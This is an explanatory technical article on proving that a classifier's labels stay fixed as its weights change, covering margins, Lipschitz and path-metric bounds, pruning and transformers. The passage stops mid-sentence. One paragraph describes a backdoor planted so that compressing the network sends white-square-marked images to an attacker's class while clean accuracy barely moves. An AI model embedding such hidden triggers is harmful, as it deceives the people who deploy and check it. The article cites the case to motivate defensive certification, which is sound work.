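# Certifying that a neural network's labels stay fixed while its weights change: Lipschitz and margin bounds

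## Labels, margins and paths through weight space

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, a label from a fixed list of classes. The label depends on the network's parameters, or weights, which are often millions or billions of numbers set during training. Engineers often change the weights afterward by training the network further on new data, averaging it with another network, or rounding the weights to fit a smaller chip. They usually hope that the labels of familiar inputs will stay the same. Certifying label stability means proving that the labels of stated inputs do not change at any weight setting between the old one and the new. Testing the network before and after the change is much easier, but it checks only those two settings.

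The vector θ contains all the network's parameters, including biases (the constants added to its weighted sums). For an input x, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the label is the class with the largest logit. The margin is the predicted class's logit minus the largest other logit. If the logits for cat, dog and horse are 5.0, 3.2 and 0.4, the label is cat and the margin is 1.8. Some two-class networks compute only a single score, in which case the label is the score's sign and the margin is its distance from zero.

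The margin can be measured from the predicted class or, as in Evans and Tanner's *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), from the true class, in which case a negative margin means a mistake. The two definitions agree whenever the network is right. Label stability doesn't require the network to be right, so a network that classifies a dog as a cat throughout the weight change still has a stable label.

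### Paths, and where they come from

A path is a continuous curve θ(t) in parameter space, with t running from 0 to 1. It is usually the straight line between two networks A and B, θ(t) = (1−t)θ_A + tθ_B. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) also studies quadratic curves, which use a third set of weights to bend the path away from the line. An input's label is stable on the path if it is the same at every t.

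The margin is easier to reason about than the label because it is a real number that changes continuously along the path. Networks are usually built from weighted sums and simple functions such as ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. These are all continuous, so the logits change continuously with t, and one logit cannot rise above another without first equaling it. The label can therefore change only where the margin reaches zero, so proving that the margin stays above zero on the whole path proves that the label never changes.

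Paths arise in practice in several ways:

- Interpolating or merging two networks means choosing a point on the line between them and using the network found there.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, moves the weights in many small steps, and the straight line from the first setting to the last is a simplified version of that route.
- Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, so that the network takes less memory.
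- A memory fault flips a bit in a stored weight and may shift that weight slightly or enormously.

In the last two cases, the weights jump from start to end and nobody runs the network in between, so the path is used only in the proof. If the margin stays positive on the whole segment, the label at the end must equal the label at the start. The converse doesn't hold, since a label can change along the segment and then change back. Such a temporary change matters if someone will use the weights in between, as in merging.

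### Two networks that agree everywhere, and the line between them

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what can go wrong. Neuron i multiplies the input x by a weight w_i, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second weight v_i. The score is the sum of the two results minus a constant b:

score = v₁·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x) − b

In network A the first neuron has (w, v) = (2, 2) and the second has (0, 0). In network B the two neurons are swapped. Since the score is a sum over the neurons, A and B compute the same function of x. This is a small example of permutation symmetry, in which swapping hidden neurons together with their weights gives a different point in parameter space but the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this symmetry.

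Now take the straight path from A to B, with the input held at x = 1. At time t both weights of the first neuron equal 2(1−t) and both weights of the second equal 2t. Each neuron contributes the product of its two weights, so the score is

s(t) = 4(1−t)² + 4t² − b

Set b = 3. The score then runs as follows.

| t | first neuron (w, v) | second neuron (w, v) | s(t) | label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | +1 | positive |
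| 0.1 | (1.8, 1.8) | (0.2, 0.2) | +0.28 | positive |
| 0.25 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | negative |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 | negative |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | +1 | positive |

Setting s(t) to zero gives 8t² − 8t + 1 = 0, whose solutions are t ≈ 0.146 and t ≈ 0.854. The label flips at the first and flips back at the second, so for about 71% of the path it differs from the label at both endpoints. This happens because the neurons' contribution shrinks between the endpoints while the constant b, which is the same in A and B, does not. At the midpoint each neuron's weights are halved, which cuts their product to a quarter, so the two neurons together supply 2 where either network alone supplied 4.

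Two sets of weights can compute the same function on every possible input, and a label can still change on the path between them. This also happens outside toy networks. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that the line between two permuted copies of one trained network tends to cross a high barrier in the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, derive examples in which the barrier on the straight line between two minima has no upper limit.

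Another path between the same two endpoints keeps the label fixed. Along it, both weights of the first neuron are 2cos(πt/2) and both weights of the second are 2sin(πt/2). This traces an arc from A to B, and the score at x = 1 is 4cos²(πt/2) + 4sin²(πt/2) − 3, which is 1 at every t. The network computes the same function all along the arc. Whether the label stays fixed therefore depends on the path, so inspecting A and B alone cannot establish it.

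However, very wide networks often do much better on the straight line. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) widened image classifiers by a factor of 16 or 32 and averaged independently trained pairs. Accuracy at the midpoint fell by only about 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points, and it stayed high even when they randomly reshuffled the neurons. Their explanation is that the logits of an L-layer network at mixing weight λ are close to λ^L times the first network's logits plus (1−λ)^L times the second's. With two layers, these coefficients are the squares in s(t).

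If that formula held exactly, every input on which the two networks agree would keep its label along the path, because a class with the largest logit in both networks also has the largest logit in any positive combination of the two. But their theorem assumes networks without biases, and this assumption matters, because the flip in the example disappears when b = 0. They also measured how well the formula fits trained networks at the midpoint and found a close fit. A close fit explains good average accuracy, but it can't guarantee the label of an input whose margin is small.

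### One input, a test set, or every input in a region

"The labels don't change" can mean at least three things, and the two-neuron network separates them neatly. For a general input x its score on the straight path is

4[(1−t)² + t²]·ReLU(x) − 3

The term in square brackets falls from 1 to ½ at the midpoint and then returns to 1. Inputs above 1.5 therefore stay positive throughout and inputs below 0.75 stay negative, but every input strictly between 0.75 and 1.5 changes label along the path.

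The narrowest claim, that the label of x = 2 is the same at every t, concerns one input and is true. A claim about a finite test set combines one such claim for each member, and for the test set {0.5, 0.7, 1.8, 2} it is also true and provable. But the claim is false for the region from 0.5 to 2, because the region contains the whole band of inputs whose labels flip, and none of the test inputs fall in that band. True claims about single inputs, however many, don't establish a claim about a region unless something else constrains the labels between those inputs.

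Most verification research holds the weights fixed and checks whether every input near some x* has the same label as x*. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) states the robustness problem this way. Label stability on a path compares each input's label with the label that input had at an earlier weight setting. A proof that all inputs near x* share its label at the starting weights therefore doesn't show that their labels stay fixed as the weights change.

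A claim about accuracy is weaker than any of these, because accuracy is an average. It can stay the same while some labels go from right to wrong and equally many go from wrong to right. A rise in accuracy also means that some labels have changed. When Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, moved wide image classifiers a tenth of the way towards a second network, test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average.

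An attacker can exploit the gap. Evans and Tanner trained an image classifier so that compressing its final layer would activate a hidden backdoor. The compressed classifier would then assign pictures with a white square in the corner to a class the attacker had chosen. Compression lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 85.9% to 85.1%, too small a drop to raise suspicion, but it raised the share of marked images assigned to the attacker's class from 10.1% to 96.2%.

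### Sound methods and complete ones

A program that checks a stability claim can return "true", "false" or "unknown". In the standard terms, which Szász and colleagues use, the program is sound if every claim for which it returns "true" is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every true claim. *FAME* (2026) describes soundness and completeness as no false positives and no false negatives, respectively.

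Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Soundness matters more for safety, and most practical tools give up some completeness to get it. For each quantity in the network, they compute a range that is guaranteed to contain it but is usually wider than necessary. If the label stays the same across these ranges, the claim is proved. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the label might still be fixed over the true, narrower ranges. A successful run produces a certificate, which is a computed result that proves the label fixed for a stated set of changes, provided its assumptions hold. Exact methods exist for ReLU networks, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and the known algorithms take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case.

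A sampled check of a path evaluates the network at finitely many values of t, so it can miss a label change between them and cannot certify that the label stays fixed. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for counterexamples is complete but unsound if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, and a sampled check is a search of this kind. In the running example with b = 2.01 instead of 3, the score is negative only within about 0.035 of the midpoint, and ten equally spaced values of t, including both ends, all return a positive label. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its measurements of loss at 21 points, which can miss a rise narrower than the spacing. If a sampled check does find a flip, however, that one counterexample refutes the claim that the label stays fixed.

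### Lipschitz bounds, in the input and in the weights

Ruling out a label flip between two points requires a limit on how fast the score can change, and the standard one is a Lipschitz bound. A function f has Lipschitz bound L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ under consideration, where ‖x − x′‖ is the size of the change from x to x′. Unless stated otherwise, *Lipschitz* usually refers to changes in the input. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) uses it in this sense, describing it as a network's worst-case sensitivity to small perturbations.

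When the weights change and the input stays fixed, the relevant bound is |f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′)| ≤ L·‖θ − θ′‖. The example shows that a bound on how the score changes with the input can't replace it. As functions of x, the scores of networks A and B both have slope at most 4. On the straight path between them, the steepest slope is 4[(1−t)² + t²], which never exceeds 4 either. An input bound of 4 therefore holds at every point on the path, but the label of x = 1 still flips.

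No single Lipschitz constant L works for all weight settings, because the sensitivity to one weight can depend on the size of another. In the term v·ReLU(wx) with x = 1 and w positive, for example, raising w by a small amount changes the score by v times that amount. Any bound must therefore specify the region where it holds. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) gives a typical bound for ReLU networks with every parameter between −1 and 1 and every input coordinate between 0 and 1. For a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, the output changes by at most 12 times the largest change in any single parameter. A straight path between two weight settings in this range stays within it, so the bound also holds along the path.

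However, the factor grows quickly with the size of the network. With 100 inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the same formula gives about 10²³, so an ordinary margin would guarantee the label only against weight changes far too small for the guarantee to be useful.

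## Bounds on how far outputs move when weights change

Most bounds on the effect of a weight change, including the one that gave a factor of 10²³, come from changing one part of the network at a time and adding up the effects. The version that changes one layer at a time is the easiest to follow.

### Swapping one layer at a time

Take a ReLU network with L layers and no biases (L now counts layers). Its output is

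f_θ(x) = W_L · ReLU(W_{L−1} ⋯ ReLU(W_1 x))

where W_l is the weight matrix of layer l. The operator norm ‖W_l‖ is the largest factor by which that matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU never lengthens a vector, and it never moves two vectors further apart.

Let θ′ be a second weight setting, with matrices W′_1 to W′_L. Let g_l be the hybrid network with the new matrices in layers 1 to l and the old ones in later layers. Then g_0 is the old network and g_L is the new one. By the triangle inequality, the size of the change in output from g_0 to g_L is at most the sum of the sizes of the L changes from one hybrid to the next.

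Each of those changes is easy to limit. The hybrids g_{l−1} and g_l have identical layers before layer l, so in both of them the same vector enters layer l, and its length is at most ‖x‖·‖W′_1‖⋯‖W′_{l−1}‖. Layer l has different matrices in the two hybrids, so its outputs differ by at most ‖W_l − W′_l‖ times that length. The later layers are identical again and stretch the difference by at most ‖W_{l+1}‖⋯‖W_L‖. Putting the larger of the old and new norms in each place and adding over the layers gives

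‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖ ≤ ‖x‖ · Σ_l ‖W_l − W′_l‖ · Π_{k≠l} max(‖W_k‖, ‖W′_k‖)

A bias is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the bound extends to biases if we enlarge each matrix to include them and carry the 1 forward. The factor ‖x‖ then becomes √(‖x‖² + 1), and the bound uses the norms of the enlarged matrices.

On the straight path between the two-neuron networks A and B, each layer has norm at most 2 and has moved by 2√2·t at time t. At x = 1 the bound is 2 · 2√2·t · 2, or about 11.3t, while the score actually changes by 8t − 8t². At t = 0.1 the bound of 1.13 is fairly close to the true change of 0.72, but at t = 1 the bound is 11.3 and the true change is zero. The gap arises because the bound adds up the sizes of effects even when they cancel each other.

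### Why every bound needs a region

Like the term v·ReLU(wx) earlier, a deep network has no single Lipschitz constant for all weight settings, and its output can grow much faster with the weights as depth increases. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) note in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* that the output of a ReLU neuron in layer d is a piecewise polynomial in the parameters, of degree at most d. For example, take a chain of ten layers with one neuron each. If every weight is w > 0 and the input is 1, the output is w¹⁰ and its slope with respect to w is 10w⁹. The slope is 10 at w = 1 and 5,120 at w = 2, and it grows without limit as w increases.

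In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) prove that changing a ReLU network's parameters moves its output by at most (2Bd)^h · P times the largest change in any parameter. Here h is the number of hidden layers, d is the largest layer width and P is the number of parameters. The bound assumes that every parameter lies between −B and B, with B at least 1, and that every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1. With nine hidden layers, B = 1 and 100 units in every layer, including input and output, the factor (2Bd)^h · P is about 5×10²⁵.

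Limiting the norm of each matrix, rather than each weight separately, gives a much smaller factor. A known result, which Gonon and colleagues take as their point of comparison, is

‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖₁ ≤ (W‖x‖∞ + 1) · W · L² · R^(L−1) · ‖θ − θ′‖∞

Here W without a subscript is the largest layer width, and R is an upper bound on an operator norm of every weight matrix, such as the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The norm ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute input coordinate, and ‖θ − θ′‖∞ is the largest change in any one weight. The left side sums the absolute changes of all the logits, so the bound also applies to the change in the margin, which involves only two of them.

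For ten layers of width 100, with R = 2 and inputs up to 1, the factor is 101 × 100 × 100 × 512, or about 5.2×10⁸. Even with a large margin of 10, the label is guaranteed to stay fixed only if no weight moves by more than about 2×10⁻⁸. If R limits the row sums, the 100 weights in a row have an average size of at most 0.02, so this limit is about a millionth of a typical weight. Rounding to 8 bits on an even grid from −0.1 to 0.1 moves weights by up to 0.0004, about 20,000 times the limit.

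The width and depth terms contribute a factor of about a million here, and R^(L−1) contributes 512. With R = 1, the same margin would cover weight changes of about 10⁻⁵. But R^(L−1) comes to dominate as networks get deeper. At 20 layers with R = 2, the whole factor is already 2×10¹². R^(L−1) also accounts for most of the gap between this result and Petersen and Zech's. If we know only that each weight is at most 1 in size, a row of 100 weights can sum to 100, and setting R = 100 gives a factor of about 10²⁴.

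This bound also holds along the whole straight path between any two networks in its region, because a weighted average of two matrices with norm at most R has norm at most R.

### Bounding the margin itself

A norm bound has to hold for the worst input and the worst pair of classes. For a particular input, we can instead run the network and measure its activations, the values that its neurons produce. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses these values to bound the change in the pairwise margin, the difference between the logits of two chosen classes i and j.

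Suppose that each weight in one hidden layer, layer N, may move by up to ε. The activations entering that layer haven't changed, and if their absolute values sum to S, each of the layer's outputs moves by at most εS. Each later hidden layer multiplies this error by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights. In the final layer only the difference between the two classes' rows of weights matters, since an error that raises both logits equally leaves their margin alone. The margin between the classes therefore changes by at most

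ε · S · (product of the later hidden layers' largest row sums) · ‖row i − row j‖₁

where the last factor sums the absolute differences between the two rows. The layers before N contribute no norms at all, because S already reflects what they do to this input. If only the final layer changes, the limit is simply 2εS, with S now the sum of the activations entering that layer. An input with S = 20 there can lose at most 0.4 of its margin when the final weights move by up to 0.01. That is a perfectly practical guarantee, and it doesn't depend on the depth of the network.

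Changing all the layers at once is harder, because the activations entering each layer change too. Tsai and colleagues add one term per layer, as in the derivation above, and need an upper limit on the activations in each term. They take this limit from a network in which every first-layer weight is shifted by ε in the direction that raises its neuron's output, and every later weight is raised by ε. The limit is valid for the first hidden layer but can fail in later layers, because raising one neuron's output lowers the next neuron's output if the weight between them is negative.

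The formula can fail even for a three-layer network without biases. Let the input be 1, let two first-layer neurons have weight 1 each, and let one second-layer neuron weight their outputs by 1 and −1. Give two classes identical final weights, so that their margin is zero, and allow every weight to move by 0.1. With all weights raised, the second-layer neuron outputs 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.22, so the formula bounds the change in margin by 2 × 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.044. But lowering the second neuron's first-layer weight to 0.9 gives 1.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40, and the margin can then change by 0.08. Replacing each later weight by its absolute value plus ε when computing the limits on the activations would make them valid, but they can be much looser. The single-layer results don't have this problem.

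The experiments use the formula as a training penalty, so they don't depend on it being a strict upper limit. Tsai and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, penalizing both the estimated loss of margin and large weight norms. They then attacked the weights, using 200 gradient steps to find harmful changes within a size limit. The area under the curve of accuracy against attack size was about twice as large for their best network as for one with standard training. Quantizing the weights to 2 bits reduced accuracy by about a third as much as it did with standard training. On the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, an ordinary convolutional network dropped from 58.7% accuracy to 13.1% (guessing among the ten classes would score 10%) when the attack moved each weight by at most 0.001.

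Such attacks give an upper limit on the true tolerance, while a bound gives a lower limit. For most of the images that network classified correctly, no valid method can certify that the label stays fixed under weight changes of 0.001. So norm bounds give very small numbers partly because the mathematics is loose and partly because the labels really are fragile.

### The same function with enormous weights

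Norm bounds have a more basic defect, which appears even when the network's function doesn't change. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ scales the neuron's output by λ. Dividing its outgoing weights by λ cancels that factor, so the network still computes the same function. This is called a rescaling symmetry.

In network A, the active neuron has weights (2, 2). Rescaling it by λ = 1,000 gives (2000, 0.002) and leaves the score unchanged for every x. Yet at x = 1, the layer-by-layer bound on the difference between the two networks is 1998 × 2 + 1.998 × 2000 = 7,992, and it grows with λ. Gonon and colleagues show that rescaling a network can make the ratio of a norm-based bound to the true change arbitrarily large.

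Gonon and colleagues measure the distance between networks in quantities that rescaling does not change. One could instead minimize the bound over all rescalings of each network, but they point out that this minimum may be hard to compute.

### The path-metric bound

Gonon and colleagues use "path" to mean a chain of connected neurons inside the network. We call these chains *routes* to avoid confusion with paths through weight space. A route starts at an input and follows connections to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. In a network with biases, routes can also start at a later neuron, and the product then includes that neuron's bias. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each route through it by λ and divides the next by λ, so every product stays the same.

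The vector Φ(θ) lists the products for all routes. The network's output is a sum over routes: each active route contributes its product times its input coordinate (or times 1 if it starts at a bias), and a route is active when every ReLU neuron on it has a positive output. The ℓ¹-path-metric between two networks is ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes in all the products. Gonon and colleagues prove that

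‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁

provided that no parameter has opposite signs in θ and θ′. A parameter may be zero in either.

The proof follows a curve from θ to θ′ on which each weight keeps its sign and the logarithm of its magnitude changes at a constant rate. For a given input, neurons switch on or off only finitely many times along this curve. Between switches, the set of active routes is fixed, so the output changes by at most the total change in the products times the input factor. Each product only increases or only decreases along the curve, so the sizes of its changes between switches add up to exactly the difference between its values at the endpoints, in absolute value.

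The sign condition is necessary. A network with one hidden neuron and both weights equal to 1 computes ReLU(x). If both weights change to −1, it computes −ReLU(−x), which differs from ReLU(x) at every x except zero. The path-metric between the two networks is still zero, because the product of the weights along the only path is 1 in both.

Pruning (setting weights to zero) always satisfies the sign condition, and so do ordinary quantization and small enough training steps. Merging two independently trained networks will usually violate it, since many weights will differ in sign. The theorem can still be applied in two steps, first from θ to the point where every weight whose sign differs is set to zero, and then from that point to θ′. For a plain layered network without biases, the theorem yields the factor max(‖x‖∞, 1)·L·W²·R^(L−1) when signs agree, and twice that when they don't. In the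 example with ten layers of width 100, these factors are about 5×10⁷ and 10⁸, so the guaranteed weight change is ten times larger when signs agree and five times larger when they don't, but still tiny. Computing the path-metric for the actual weights gives a larger improvement because it avoids the worst case over a region.

No weight changes sign on the line from A to B, so the theorem applies. The products along the two routes are 4(1−t)² and 4t². They start at 4 and 0, and their distances from those starting values add up to 8t. The table gives the change in score at x = 1 and both bounds on it.

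| t | true change | path-metric bound | layer-by-layer bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.66 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.00 | 11.3 |

The path-metric removes only differences due to rescaling. In the last row, A and B differ by a permutation of neurons, and the distance between them is still 8.

A small path-metric between two sets of weights does not limit how far the outputs move along the straight line between them. The path-metric between (2, 2) and its rescaled copy (2000, 0.002) is zero, and the two networks agree on every input. But halfway along the line the weights are (1001, 1.001). Their product is about 1,002, which raises the score at x = 1 from 1 to about 999. A bound that covers the straight path must therefore limit the metric from the starting weights at every t, not just at t = 1. The curve in the proof avoids this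 problem because each product moves steadily from its old value to its new one.

### Two forward passes

A network with ten layers and 100 units in each, including input and output, has 10²² routes, too many to list the product for each one. The total size of these products, the path-norm ‖Φ(θ)‖₁, can still be computed quickly. It equals the sum of the network's outputs on an input of all ones, after every parameter is replaced by its absolute value and every max-pooling step (which keeps the largest of several values) by a sum. Gonon and colleagues timed this computation at 15 milliseconds for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 12 million parameters.

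Two such passes give the path-norms of θ and θ′. Their difference equals the path-metric if no route's product is larger in absolute value in θ′ than in θ. This holds for pruning and for quantization that always rounds toward zero. Rounding every weight away from zero also works, with the roles of the two networks reversed. In all these cases, every weight grows or shrinks steadily along the straight line from θ to θ′, and so does every product, so the bound for θ′ also holds at every point between.

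In other cases the difference between the path-norms can be smaller than the path-metric, so using it as a bound would be unsound. Leaving out the constant b, networks A and B both have path-norm 4, so the difference is 0, but the path-metric is 8. Rounding to the nearest value can cause the same problem, because it moves some weights up and others down. Gonon and colleagues prove a separate upper bound for such cases, after rescaling each network to a standard form, but leave its tightness to future work.

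Two passes are still enough if one uses the larger magnitude of each weight across θ and θ′ and the other uses the smaller. As long as no weight changes sign, the magnitude of each route's product at θ, at θ′ and anywhere on the line between them lies between its values in these two passes. The difference between the two path-norms is therefore an upper bound on the metric for the whole line. For A and B this bound is 8, which equals the metric exactly.

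### What the bound does for pruning

Gonon and colleagues used the theorem to decide which weights to prune. They score each weight by its path-magnitude, which is the sum, over all paths through that weight, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along the path. Removing a set of weights changes the output of a single-output network by at most the sum of their path-magnitudes, times max(‖x‖∞, 1). One automatic differentiation of the path-norm gives the scores for all weights. This took 32 milliseconds for ResNet-18 and 61 for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. Sorting weights by plain magnitude is faster, at 3.2 and 1.4 milliseconds, but rescaling the network changes those magnitudes.

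To test the method, they trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs, and pruned 10% to 80% of its weights in a single step. They then reset the remaining weights to their values after the fifth pass through the training data, and retrained. In some runs they first multiplied randomly chosen channels by 128 or 4,096 and compensated in the next layer, so the network still computed the same function. The unpruned network was 67.7% accurate.

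| Weights pruned | path-magnitude | magnitude | magnitude, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

On an ordinary network, path-magnitude pruning is slightly less accurate than plain magnitude pruning, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Its advantage appears only after rescaling, which doesn't affect path-magnitude pruning but ruins magnitude pruning at high pruning levels. Because the networks are retrained after pruning, these accuracies test how well the method chooses weights, not how tight the guarantee is. The guarantee compares the network just before and just after pruning, and retraining then changes all the remaining weights.

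### Transformers

The path-metric theorem covers convolutions, pooling, skip connections and batch normalization, but not attention, the central operation in transformers and hence in language models. An attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). It scores pairs of tokens by multiplying queries with keys, uses the softmax function to turn each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and averages the values with those weights. Because softmax uses exponentials, the output is no longer a piecewise polynomial in the parameters and can't be written as a sum over routes.

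The layer-by-layer argument also needs a limit on how much each later layer can amplify a change in its input, and standard attention has no such limit. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) recounts a 2021 proof by Kim and colleagues that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs. The softmax step does have a bound. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) uses the fact that the attention weights it produces change, in total, by at most twice the largest change in any score. But the scores are products of token vectors, so the larger the vectors are, the more a small change in them can alter the scores. Kim and colleagues instead based the scores on distances between vectors, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on how large the input vectors are, though it still grows with the length of the text.

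For standard attention one must limit the inputs as well as the weights, and then the argument goes through block by block. (A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a small feedforward network.) *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) sets this out clearly. If each block amplifies a change in its input by at most a, and a change of η in its own weights moves its output by at most cη, then the difference after block j is at most a times the difference after block j−1, plus cη. Over J blocks this adds up to

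cη · (1 + a + a² + ⋯ + a^(J−1))

With 24 blocks, the sum in brackets is about 88 when a = 1.1 and about 17 million when a = 2. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) derives the same pattern with a separate weight change for each block, which shows that changes in early blocks add the most to the bound, since every later block can amplify them.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router usually sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. If a small weight change makes the router pick a different subnetwork, the output can jump. No Lipschitz bound holds across a jump, and the label can change without the margin passing through zero. Certifying such a model therefore requires either proving that the routing stays fixed or handling each switch separately.

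Much of this recent work aims instead to prove generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) prove one for deep transformers with standard softmax attention in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*. The Lipschitz factor often enters such proofs only through its logarithm, so even an enormous factor has little effect on the final bound, and there is little reason to work out the constants. For example, *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* bounds the activations after block l by U^(C(l+1)), where U grows with the weight limit, among other things, and C is an unspecified constant. That is enough for a theorem about learning, but it gives no number to compare with a margin.

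*Beyond LoRA* (2026) comes closer to the question of label stability, because it bounds the gap between a pretrained model's output and its fine-tuned version's. For one attention head whose output matrix W_O stays frozen, the gap is at most

L_σ · ‖X‖ · ‖ΔW_QKV‖ · ‖W_O‖

where X is the input, ΔW_QKV is the change in the query, key and value weights, and L_σ is a Lipschitz bound for the attention operation. Fine-tuning W_O as well adds a term proportional to its change. Anyone with both sets of weights can compute the matrix norms. L_σ is the difficult part, since for standard attention it is finite only when the inputs are bounded.

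To extend the bound from one head to a whole model, we multiply such factors over all the blocks. Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) show in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that this product can be very large even when training limits it. Their bounds are for input changes, but amplification by later layers enters weight bounds in the same way. Their transformer with 145 million parameters predicted internet text with 21% accuracy when they kept its bound below 10. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

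## What a margin and a Lipschitz bound prove along a path

A label stays the same if its margin is larger than any reduction in the margin that the weight change can cause. To certify the label, we therefore need both the margin and a limit on how far the network's outputs can move.

### The basic certificate

Fix an input x and a path θ(t), and let c be the label at t = 0. Let m(t) be the logit of class c minus the largest other logit at θ(t). The class c stays the same throughout, so m(t) turns negative once another class overtakes it. Suppose that B(t) is a proven limit on how far this margin can have moved by time t, so that |m(t) − m(0)| ≤ B(t). The certificate is then:

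If B(s) < m(0) for every s from 0 to t, the label is c at every s from 0 to t.

The proof is that m(s) ≥ m(0) − B(s) > 0. If B never decreases, checking B(t) is enough. Otherwise B(s) has to be checked at every s, because a bound can be small at the end of a path and large in the middle, as with the path-metric on the line between a network and its rescaled copy.

Now suppose the margin has a Lipschitz bound L with respect to the weights, in a region that contains the path. The label is then fixed as long as

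‖θ(t) − θ(0)‖ < m(0)/L

On a straight path from θ_A to θ_B, the bound guarantees that the label stays fixed for t < m(0)/(L·‖θ_B − θ_A‖). If the region where L holds contains the whole ball of radius m(0)/L around the starting weights, the label is fixed throughout that ball. The bound can therefore be conservative for a single path, because it allows for directions that reduce the margin but that the path never takes.

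### Where the factor √2 comes from

Many bounds limit the change in the whole vector of logits, but a margin can change by more than that vector does. In the earlier example, the logits were 5.0 for cat and 3.2 for dog, a margin of 1.8. If cat falls by 0.9 and dog rises by 0.9, they tie at 4.1 and the margin falls to zero, but the logit vector has moved by only √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.27.

If the logit vector moves a Euclidean distance of at most D, the gap between any two logits changes by at most √2·D. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the gap is the dot product of the logits with a vector that has one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has Euclidean length √2. Every other class's logit starts at least m(0) below the top one, so the label cannot change while √2·D < m(0). Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved this certificate for changes to the input in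 *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), and Evans and Tanner adapted it to changes in the weights.

The factor is 2 if D bounds the change in each logit separately, and 1 if D bounds the sum of the absolute changes across logits, as in the path-metric bound. A network with a single score needs no factor, since its margin can't change by more than the score does.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that these factors are the best possible in general. The final layer shows why for weight changes. Let z be the vector of activations entering that layer. The smallest weight change that erases a margin m subtracts m·z/(2‖z‖²) from the predicted class's row of weights and adds the same vector to the rival class's row. This change has size m/(√2·‖z‖). The logits have Lipschitz bound ‖z‖ in the final layer's weights, so the certified radius is also m/(√2·‖z‖),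 which makes it exact for this layer.

Evans and Tanner tested their exact formula on a small five-layer network with four classes. For one input, the formula gave 0.105 as the smallest final-layer change that would flip the label. They then trained the final layer to flip that label while penalizing large changes. With a moderate penalty, the label flipped after a change of 0.112. A stronger penalty held the change to 0.091, and the label stayed the same.

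When only earlier layers change, the bound with the factor √2 is often looser than necessary. As in the earlier bound on the pairwise margin, the gap between the logits of classes c and j changes by at most ‖w_c − w_j‖ times the change in z, where w_c and w_j are the classes' rows in the final weight matrix. Tsuzuku and colleagues give this pairwise bound for input changes. For two classes with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), the pairwise factor is 2, while √2 times the norm of the whole matrix is 6, so the pairwise bound certifies changes in z three times as large. With more than two classes, one must check every other class against the predicted one, because the class with the second-largest logit may not be the one that could overtake it after the smallest change in z.

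### Adding up the sensitivity along the path

A single L has to cover the steepest point in its region, even if the path is mostly somewhere flatter. A local constant avoids this. Let ℓ(s) be the steepest rate, in any direction, at which the margin can change with the weights near θ(s), and let ‖θ′(s)‖ be the speed of the path. Then

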